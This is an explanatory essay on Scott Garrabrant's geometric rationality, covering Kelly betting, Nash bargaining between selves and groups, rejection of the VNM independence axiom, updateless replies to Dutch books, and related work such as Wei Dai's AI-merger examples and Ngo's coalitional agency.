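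Garrabrant suggests thinking of the narrator's tails-self, who exists if the coin lands tails, as the rightful owner of 40% of the money. The heads-self would then bet his $60 on heads, and the tails-self would bet his $40 on tails. The two bets mostly cancel, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads and final wealth of $120 or $80. This is the Kelly bet, which maximizes 0.6 ln(100 + b) + 0.4 ln(100 − b), where b is the amount bet on heads.

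The cancellation matters more if the bookmaker takes a cut. Suppose a winning bet pays only 95 cents per dollar. If both selves still bet their own shares, the narrator ends up with $117 after heads and $78 after tails, and wastes money by betting against himself. Garrabrant has the selves Nash bargain instead, with no money as the zero point and utility proportional to wealth. The narrator then maximizes

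0.6 ln(100 + 0.95b) + 0.4 ln(100 − b),

which gives b = $17.89. He ends up with $117 after heads and $82.11 after tails.

The heads-self gets the same amount as before, and the tails-self gets the whole saving. To see why, suppose they trade with each other before going to the bookmaker. The heads-self wants to exchange his $60 in the tails world for money in the heads world, and the bookmaker pays 95 cents per dollar. The tails-self has $40 in the heads world to sell. At the bookmaker's rate, this buys him $42.11 in the tails world, bringing his total there to $82.11. The heads-self then takes his remaining $17.89 to the bookmaker. He gets the bookmaker's rate on both trades, so only the tails-self saves a fee.

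The usual argument for Kelly betting is that, after enough bets, someone who follows Kelly's rule will almost certainly have more money than someone who bets differently. Garrabrant's argument applies even to a single bet, and he doesn't assume that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. He does assume that possible selves have a claim to a share of the money, which someone who maximizes expected wealth denies. If money also has diminishing value for each self, the bargain makes the narrator even more cautious. When utility is the logarithm of one dollar plus wealth, the bet at even odds falls from $20 to about $17, and Garrabrant was not sure he endorsed going this far.

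Garrabrant also uses the idea to explain why some gamblers bet only half of what Kelly's rule recommends. Suppose the narrator puts equal trust in his own estimate of 60% and the market's estimate of 50%. He can think of himself as two bettors with $50 each, one of whom bets $10 on heads while the other doesn't bet. If he treated the two estimates as ordinary hypotheses, a run of wins would shift money toward his own. A half-Kelly bettor moves some of the winnings back each time, so he keeps deferring to the market. Garrabrant thinks this may be sensible for someone who doesn't fully trust their own reasoning.

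### Where to add and where to multiply

Heads and tails are just two ways the world might be, and standard decision theory would average over them. Whether to average or multiply therefore depends on what counts as one party. Garrabrant calls the line between averaging and multiplying the AM-GM boundary, after the arithmetic and geometric means. When we add within a cluster, he describes the cluster as one person whose parts may exploit each other, meaning that it maximizes a total even if some parts get nothing. In these terms, the pooled bargain put all five gaming parts in one cluster.

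If the clusters are too large, one member can take everything, as Cookie Monster did. In Garrabrant's other example, an agent chooses every day between a safe action worth 9 and a second action worth 10. The agent gives a 10% chance that wolves will eat it if it takes the second action, which would be worth −100. The average value of the second action is therefore −1, so the agent always plays safe and never learns that there are no wolves.

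Thompson sampling avoids this. Each day, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and takes the action that is best if that hypothesis is true. Garrabrant shows that this is the same as multiplying across hypotheses and adding within each one. This agent risks the wolves on about 90% of days at first, and each safe return lowers the probability it assigns to them. In his model, the probability of taking the right action approaches 1. However, the agent in the model can carry on after any mistake, so the result hardly applies to dangers that are real and fatal.

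If the clusters are too small, the agent may never maximize anything. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, by the LessWrong user MorgneticField, gives an example of an agent with ten equally weighted parts that each want a different thing, such as dollars, bananas or pearls. If each action produces only one of these, the agent takes each action with 10% probability. This holds even if one action produces a million dollars and another a single banana, because the amounts only change the units of each part's utility.

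A commenter described a related problem with Thompson sampling. A suitcase has a six-digit lock. Guessing the combination is worth 10 if right and 1 if wrong, while passing is worth 9. If each combination is a separate hypothesis, Thompson sampling never passes, because passing isn't the best action under any of them. If all the combinations belong to one hypothesis, it passes. The commenter noted that the problem comes from considering only the best action under each hypothesis, not from multiplying. A direct Nash bargain between the combinations, with a zero point at 0, would result in passing, because passing is worth 9 under every combination.

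Garrabrant thinks where the boundary belongs depends on context. He is happy for his own parts to exploit each other in some matters but not in others, and he thinks the same about his family, his country and his species. Two commenters proposed commensurability as a more definite criterion. On this view, we add within groups whose members have a common currency and are willing to sacrifice for each other, and multiply between groups that do not share these.

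Garrabrant multiplies even when the parts share a currency. The heads-self and the tails-self both count in dollars, and the gaming parts all count in hours, so a common currency is not enough to explain his choices. Willingness to sacrifice fits better, since the gaming parts are separate parties precisely because they will not give up their own play for each other's. But this makes the boundary depend on what the parts would agree to, which is hard to observe. The commenters were unsure about different views of the facts within one person. One found it strange to treat them as incommensurable, and the other thought it was fine.

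### Do group lines matter?

Multiplying is attractive partly because how we divide parties into groups might not matter. Under majority rule, it matters a great deal, because whoever controls 51% of a group controls all its votes. Garrabrant argues that his betting rule avoids this problem, and gives an example involving two friends.

Kelly also has $100, but thinks the coin has a 90% chance of landing tails. She bets $80 on tails while the narrator bets $20 on heads, for a net bet of $60 on tails. Marge has $200 and thinks the other two are equally likely to be right, so she gives tails a 65% chance. She also bets $60 on tails. One person with their combined wealth and averaged beliefs therefore bets the same as the two of them together. If all three maximized expected wealth instead, Marge would bet $200 on tails, and the other two's bets would cancel out.

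Marge's bet also equals the net bet of the narrator and Kelly in the next round. The coin lands heads, leaving the narrator with $120, Kelly with $20 and Marge with $140. The narrator now bets $24 on heads and Kelly bets $16 on tails, for a net bet of $8 on heads. The narrator had given heads a 60% chance and Kelly had given it 10%, so by Bayes' rule Marge now trusts the narrator six times as much as Kelly, which is also the ratio of their wealth. Her probability of heads rises to 37/70, and she too bets $8 on heads.

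The example depends on even odds. If a winning bet pays 95 cents per dollar, the narrator and Kelly make a net bet of $61.58 on tails in the first round, while Marge bets $56.32. The difference disappears if the narrator and Kelly first trade with each other at the bookmaker's rate, as the two selves did. So without even odds, the group has to bargain internally before it can act like one person.

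MorgneticField found a more serious exception, which arises when groups bargain with each other as groups. Suppose the members of group B have formed a team that maximizes the weighted product of their gains, s_B, and group C has done the same with s_C. If all the members bargained together, they would maximize s_B × s_C. But each group also has a fallback, namely the score it would reach without the other group. Call these scores D_B and D_C. If the groups Nash bargain, they maximize

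(s_B − D_B)(s_C − D_C) = s_B s_C − D_C s_B − D_B s_C + D_B D_C.

The last term is constant, but the two middle terms can change the choice. Suppose D_B is 3 and D_C is 1, and the groups must choose between two plans.

| Plan | s_B | s_C | All members together: s_B × s_C | Group against group: (s_B − 3)(s_C − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 4 | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| Tilted toward B | 7 | 2 | 14 | 4 |

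The members bargaining together would choose the even plan, and the groups would choose the tilted one. Group B does well because it can already achieve a lot without C.

The cross terms vanish only if both fallback scores are zero. Each score is a product, so it is zero when at least one member of the group would gain nothing from belonging to it if the groups did not cooperate. A group that benefits all its members even on its own therefore changes the result by bargaining as a group. In the example with Kelly and Marge, everyone's zero point is having no money, and no group has a fallback of its own, so the problem never comes up.

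MorgneticField thought this was not what Garrabrant had hoped for, but did not see it as purely a defect. Neighborhoods may have their own needs that they want represented, and their institutions can help members reach agreement more easily. If so, a method that ignored group boundaries would also ignore something the members had built.

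## Preferring a coin flip to either outcome

Suppose Alice and Bob both want a hat, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. If Alice gets it with probability q, their expected utilities are q and 1 − q. A weighted sum of these changes at a constant rate as q rises, so it is largest when the person with more weight gets the hat for certain. With equal weights, it is the same for every q. A coin flip can therefore tie with both outcomes under a weighted sum, but it can never score higher than both. The geometric mean, √(q(1 − q)), is 0 if either person gets the hat for certain and 0.5 for a fair coin flip. If Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, the weighted geometric mean is largest when Alice has a 60% chance of getting the hat.

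This preference violates independence. The group is indifferent between Alice getting the hat and Bob getting it. Mixing each option with an even chance that Bob gets the hat turns the first into a fair coin flip and leaves the second as Bob getting it for certain. Independence requires the group to remain indifferent, but the group prefers the coin flip. The economist Peter Diamond used a very similar case against Harsanyi's theorem in 1967, arguing that a coin flip is better because it gives both people a fair chance.

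In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, Garrabrant gives a general definition. A preference between lotteries is geometrically rational if there is a probability distribution P over utility functions, with values between 0 and 1, such that L ⪯ M if and only if

G_{U∼P} E_{O∼L} U(O) ≤ G_{U∼P} E_{O∼M} U(O).

As before, the ordinary average over the lottery's outcomes O comes first, followed by the geometric expectation over the utility functions U. If P puts all its probability on one utility function, the result is ordinary expected utility. Garrabrant thought the definition wasn't good enough to use beyond that post.

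A commenter asked why Garrabrant didn't also use the geometric average for the outcomes. That rule would satisfy the VNM axioms as long as no utility is zero, so independence fails only because he combines geometric and arithmetic averages.

### Atlanta, Boston or California

Garrabrant's own example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob also has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like much more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They will take the job if he gets it, and they need a fallback in case he doesn't.

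Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit his description:

| | Alice | Bob | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Boston | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| California | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.558 | 1.50 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.546 | 1.51 |

When Atlanta and Boston are the only options, Boston has the larger product. With an 80% chance of California, Atlanta is the better fallback, because Bob already expects to do well and the couple can favor Alice if the job falls through. Boston has the larger sum in both cases.

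### The Dutch book and the updateless reply

The usual defense of independence is that people who violate it will accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Closed Limelike Curves, a LessWrong user who defends the axiom, quotes a version with two trades. Suppose the couple's fallback is Boston. Before they hear about the job, someone offers to change it to Atlanta for a penny, and they accept. If the job falls through, the same person offers to change it back for another penny. If they now prefer Boston, they accept again, and end up there two cents poorer than if they had refused the first trade. If Bob gets the job, they end up in California one cent poorer than if they had refused.

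Garrabrant calls this a Dutch book, although *there are no coherence theorems* points out that, strictly, Dutch book arguments constrain only people's degrees of belief and not their preferences. He replies that the couple would refuse the second trade. They chose Atlanta because Bob does so well in the worlds where he gets the job, and they don't disregard those worlds when they learn that they aren't in one. In Garrabrant's terms, they are updateless, meaning they keep to the policy they would have chosen in advance. He applies this even if they never made a plan. If the job offer came and was then withdrawn overnight, they could ask what fallback they would have agreed on, and move to Atlanta.

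The rescaling in Nash's proof explains why this protects them. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 0.68 and Bob expects 0.82. If we divide their utilities by these numbers, Atlanta is worth 1/0.68 + 0.1/0.82, or about 1.59, and Boston is worth about 1.55. Someone who maximized this sum would choose Atlanta after the job fell through, without considering California. So once the couple have settled on a plan, they act like an ordinary expected utility maximizer with fixed scaling factors, which can't be exploited this way. They can be exploited only if they bargain again after the bad news, because that changes the factors to 1/0.6 and 1/0.55 and makes Boston the better choice. They differ from an ordinary maximizer only in cases like the hat, where the rescaled sum is tied and they have to flip a coin and accept the result.

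The economist Mark Machina gave a similar reply in 1989. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. When the loser asks her to toss again, she refuses because that child has already had a chance. The mother tossed her coin to be fair. Alice and Bob's case requires more, because Bob must count a job he never got as part of his share even though nobody designed the job market to be fair to him.

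*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* notes that an updateless agent also has to keep track of the plan it is carrying out, instead of treating each decision separately. It adds that discovering a new option can reverse the agent's preference between two old ones, and that an updateless decision theory probably wouldn't solve this.

### One utility function, or a side payment

One commenter thought the example gave no reason to abandon independence, because the couple could have a single utility function that depends on both the city and whether the offer came. Atlanta after a failed application would then be a different outcome from Atlanta with no application, and could have a higher utility.

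This works for an 80% chance, but the couple's choice also depends on how likely the offer was. If that chance is p, the product is (1 − 0.4p)(0.1 + 0.9p) with Atlanta as the fallback and 0.6(0.55 + 0.45p) with Boston. Atlanta has the higher product only when p is between about 0.64 and 1. At 50%, the couple would choose Boston, with a product of 0.465 against 0.44. A utility function that depends only on the offer not coming must rank the two cities the same way whether the chance was 80% or 50%. To match the couple's choices, it would also have to depend on the offer's probability.

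The commenter also complained that it is strange for an agent's preferences to depend on its beliefs, as they do in the calculation. Garrabrant accepts this dependence because he thinks the couple care about fairness and that fairness depends partly on what happens in other possible worlds.

Another commenter proposed insurance, in which Bob would promise to compensate Alice if the job fell through and they moved to Boston. Compared with living in Atlanta, Alice would then lose 0.4 and Bob would gain 0.45. If Bob could transfer utility to her one for one, any transfer between these amounts would leave both of them better off than in Atlanta. Garrabrant agreed that adding is right when people can compensate each other at a fixed rate, but he had deliberately chosen a decision so large that compensation would be inefficient. His example therefore shows a problem with adding only where people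 can't easily compensate each other. That condition is more plausible for a choice of home than for most things a couple disagrees about.

### A preference or a mechanism

Closed Limelike Curves objected to calling the couple's rule a preference, because by Harsanyi's theorem only a utilitarian rule gives a group preferences that are rational in the way an individual's are. Groups may have good reasons to use other rules, such as limited information or the need to give members an incentive to be honest. But Closed Limelike Curves argued that we should call these rules mechanisms or institutions, or use an existing name such as Nash bargaining, because calling them a kind of rationality leads people to think that the rules refute the VNM axioms.

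Harsanyi's theorem can't settle this, because Garrabrant rejects its premise that a group must obey independence. In a related exchange about whether the couple has preferences, he asked whether Bob has preferences if the couple doesn't, and why. For the couple alone, it matters little whether we call their rule a preference or a mechanism. But if Bob is also a collection of parties, as Garrabrant thinks, then calling the couple's rule a mere mechanism raises the same doubt about Bob, and the theorem assumes that individuals like Bob have preferences.

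### When everyone expects to lose

A further objection comes from a debate about prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, compares two ways of applying this view to risky choices. Both use a strictly increasing and strictly concave function f, so each extra unit of well-being counts for less than the one before. The ex-post version applies f to the well-being people end up with, then takes the expected total. The ex-ante version applies f to each person's expected well-being, then adds up the results. If f is the logarithm, the ex-ante version ranks options by the logarithm of the equal-weight Nash product, with zero points at a well-being of 0.

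The ex-post version satisfies independence. A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested something close to it, which was to give more to whichever spouse turns out to have had bad luck. If the job falls through, Bob is the unlucky one, so they would move to Boston. But the ex-post version can go against what everyone wants. Suppose Alice is the only person affected, and she can have either 1 for certain or an even chance of 1.7 or 0.5. The gamble gives her an expected 1.1, but the ex-post version with a logarithm chooses the certain 1, because 1.7 × 0.5 is less than 1.

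The ex-ante version avoids this in a single choice, but Gustafsson shows that it fails over a series of choices. Suppose we toss a fair coin. After heads, we can give Alice and Bob 1 each, or give Alice 1.7 and Bob 0.5. After tails, we have the same choice with their roles reversed. If we maximize the product after seeing the coin, we choose the equal option either way, since 1 is more than 0.85, so each person expects 1 before the toss. If we always chose the unequal option, each would expect 1.1. Gustafsson's proof works for any strictly concave f, so it covers the Nash rule if we apply the rule afresh at each step.

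An updateless group avoids this problem by comparing whole plans before the toss. The unequal plan has a product of 1.21, so the group adopts it and keeps to it. Gustafsson calls this response resolute choice and rejects it for two main reasons.

One objection is that, after the coin lands, the group knowingly benefits the better-off person at the expense of the worse-off one. He thinks expectations from before the toss should no longer matter, since everyone now knows the result. This is a serious problem for prioritarians, who want to help whoever is worse off. Garrabrant's couple can accept the outcome because they care about each person's share across possible worlds, but this requires giving weight to possibilities they know did not happen.

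His other objection is harder for Garrabrant to avoid. Resolute choice needs a starting point from which to calculate everyone's expectations, and any choice of one seems arbitrary. If each agent starts from their own first decision, the problem returns when Alice decides after heads and Bob decides after tails. If everyone starts from the beginning of time, it is unclear what expectation to assign to people who might never have existed. The couple's move raises the same difficulty. Suppose Bob had only a 10% chance of a job in California a year before they made their plan. From that starting point, they would have chosen Boston as the fallback, and an updateless couple would keep to it even after his chances rose to 80%. Garrabrant doesn't say which starting point is right, so the couple can't tell where to live, even though they can avoid exploitation.

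### Agents that would refuse to merge

Wei Dai had already questioned whether groups should satisfy the standard axioms in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). He imagined two AIs. One wants at least 60% of the accessible universe turned into paperclips, and the other wants the same for staples. Each gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. They could fight, which might ruin both, or build a joint successor that maximizes the sum of their utilities. But the successor would pursue whichever goal had even a slightly better chance of success, so the AI with the less promising goal would refuse to merge. Both could accept a successor that preferred a 50/50 chance of pursuing either goal to pursuing one for certain, but no expected utility maximizer can strictly prefer a coin flip to both of its outcomes.

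One reader replied that the two AIs could toss a trusted coin and then build a successor that maximizes the winner's utility. The successor would satisfy the VNM axioms, but the two AIs would still have preferred the toss to either result. Another reader asked why the odds should be even, since the weaker AI might settle for less if it expected to lose a war. In bargaining terms, this is a question about the zero point.

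In Dai's second example, two AIs with different beliefs find a safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which they could otherwise spend on something worth 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but their guesses differ. Separately, each would try its guess, for an expected value of 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance of being right. Trying one would then be worth only 1.35, which is less than 2, so it would try neither. The AIs would therefore refuse to merge, even though they value the same things.

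In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, StrivingForLegibility treats Harsanyi's theorem as an impossibility result. When two people divide money that each values at a constant rate, no weighted sum of their utilities ranks a compromise above both all-or-nothing splits, so a group that satisfies the VNM axioms can't represent what the two would voluntarily agree to.

This depends on the tradeoff being constant. If each extra dollar is worth less to a person than the one before, a weighted sum can choose a compromise. A weighted sum can also work when costs are uncertain. In a discussion of a similar example with cake, a commenter pointed out that if Alice and Bob are equally likely to be the cheaper one to provide with cake, both can expect more cake if they agree to give it all to whoever turns out to be cheaper. So Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with many agreements, provided people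 can choose their weights in advance and trust each other to keep to them.

### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, doubts that people can count on such conditions. In 2024 and 2025, he developed an approach called coalitional agency, which treats an agent as a coalition of subagents that compete and cooperate. He cites Garrabrant's rejection of independence as an influence. Ngo accepts that two parties could toss a coin to decide whose goals their joint agent will pursue, but he objects that the loser would then have a strong incentive to break the deal and that the parties may lie about their utilities. He therefore wants coalitions to choose procedures in which each member does best by being honest, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose a piece. He suggests prediction markets for combining beliefs, auctions for choosing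 plans and votes for settling values.

Ngo acknowledged that the approach was speculative. It also relies on members keeping commitments that earlier, less informed versions of them made. He hopes agents will do so because they want their future selves to keep commitments too, but he hasn't shown that they would.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) formalize part of this idea in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent each subagent i by a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes and use the logarithm of Pᵢ as its utility, so a subagent favors the outcomes it considers likely. A linear pool averages the distributions. A logarithmic pool takes their weighted geometric mean and rescales it so the probabilities sum to 1. A subagent gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pool than under its own distribution.

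Suppose two subagents each give 80% to a shared favorite, 19% to their own second choice and 1% to the other's second choice. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives about 90% to the shared favorite and 5% to each second choice, and each subagent's expected utility rises from −0.54 to −0.51. The linear pool gives 80% to the favorite and 10% to each second choice. Each subagent's expected utility then falls to −0.81, because the other's second choice, which it strongly dislikes, has become more likely.

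Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool can never make some members better off and none worse off. With only two outcomes, a logarithmic pool can't do this either for two subagents with different distributions, but with three or more outcomes it can benefit every member. They also show that some groups have no set of weights that benefits everyone. These results give geometric averaging an advantage that doesn't depend on intuitions about fairness. However, they concern the pooling of distributions, not the product of expected utilities in Nash bargaining, and they assume a close link between what a subagent expects and what it wants.

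### What could replace independence

If groups can violate independence, we might still want some weaker condition to take its place. In 2023, Garrabrant asked for axioms that would guarantee a concave value function. A value function V assigns a number to each lottery, and it is concave if

V(pA + (1 − p)B) ≥ pV(A) + (1 − p)V(B).

Under expected utility, a lottery is worth exactly the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. Under concavity, it can be worth more than that average, as the coin flip for the hat is.

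Garrabrant interprets concavity as the ability to compromise. Someone with a concave value function gets at least half the value from a 50% chance of what they want. Two such people can toss a coin for the hat without losing any total value, which makes it easier to cooperate through methods such as Nash bargaining. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy arrived at the same mathematical object by a different route. As Garrabrant understands it, they are interested in guarantees, so they look at the worst-case utility over a set of possible utility functions.

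Garrabrant kept completeness, transitivity and continuity, and replaced independence with two weaker conditions. If A is at least as good as B, then any mixture of the two is at least as good as B. If A is strictly better than B, then any mixture that includes some chance of A is strictly better than B. These conditions allow a mixture to be better than both A and B.

These axioms are too weak. Garrabrant found a counterexample in which the value of a lottery depends on a single probability, rising to a peak and then falling. The curve is momentarily flat at one point on the way up, and has a nonzero slope where it passes through the same value on the way down. Only the order of the values matters, so we can stretch the vertical scale, but no stretching makes this curve concave. Removing the flat spot would require stretching the scale infinitely at that value. This would make the curve infinitely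 steep at the matching point on the way down, which is impossible for a concave curve except at its ends.

Sam Eisenstat, another contributor to the discussion, proved a weaker result. If the number of outcomes is finite, the three standard axioms and the first of Garrabrant's new conditions guarantee a quasi-concave value function. This means that a mixture is never worth less than the worse of its two parts:

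V(pA + (1 − p)B) ≥ min(V(A), V(B)).

Quasi-concavity allows a group to prefer a coin flip between two outcomes to either one, but it doesn't guarantee that a 50% chance of something provides half its value. Garrabrant still wanted axioms that would guarantee concavity. He doubted there were simple ones, because concavity depends on how much better one lottery is than another, and a preference relation only ranks them.
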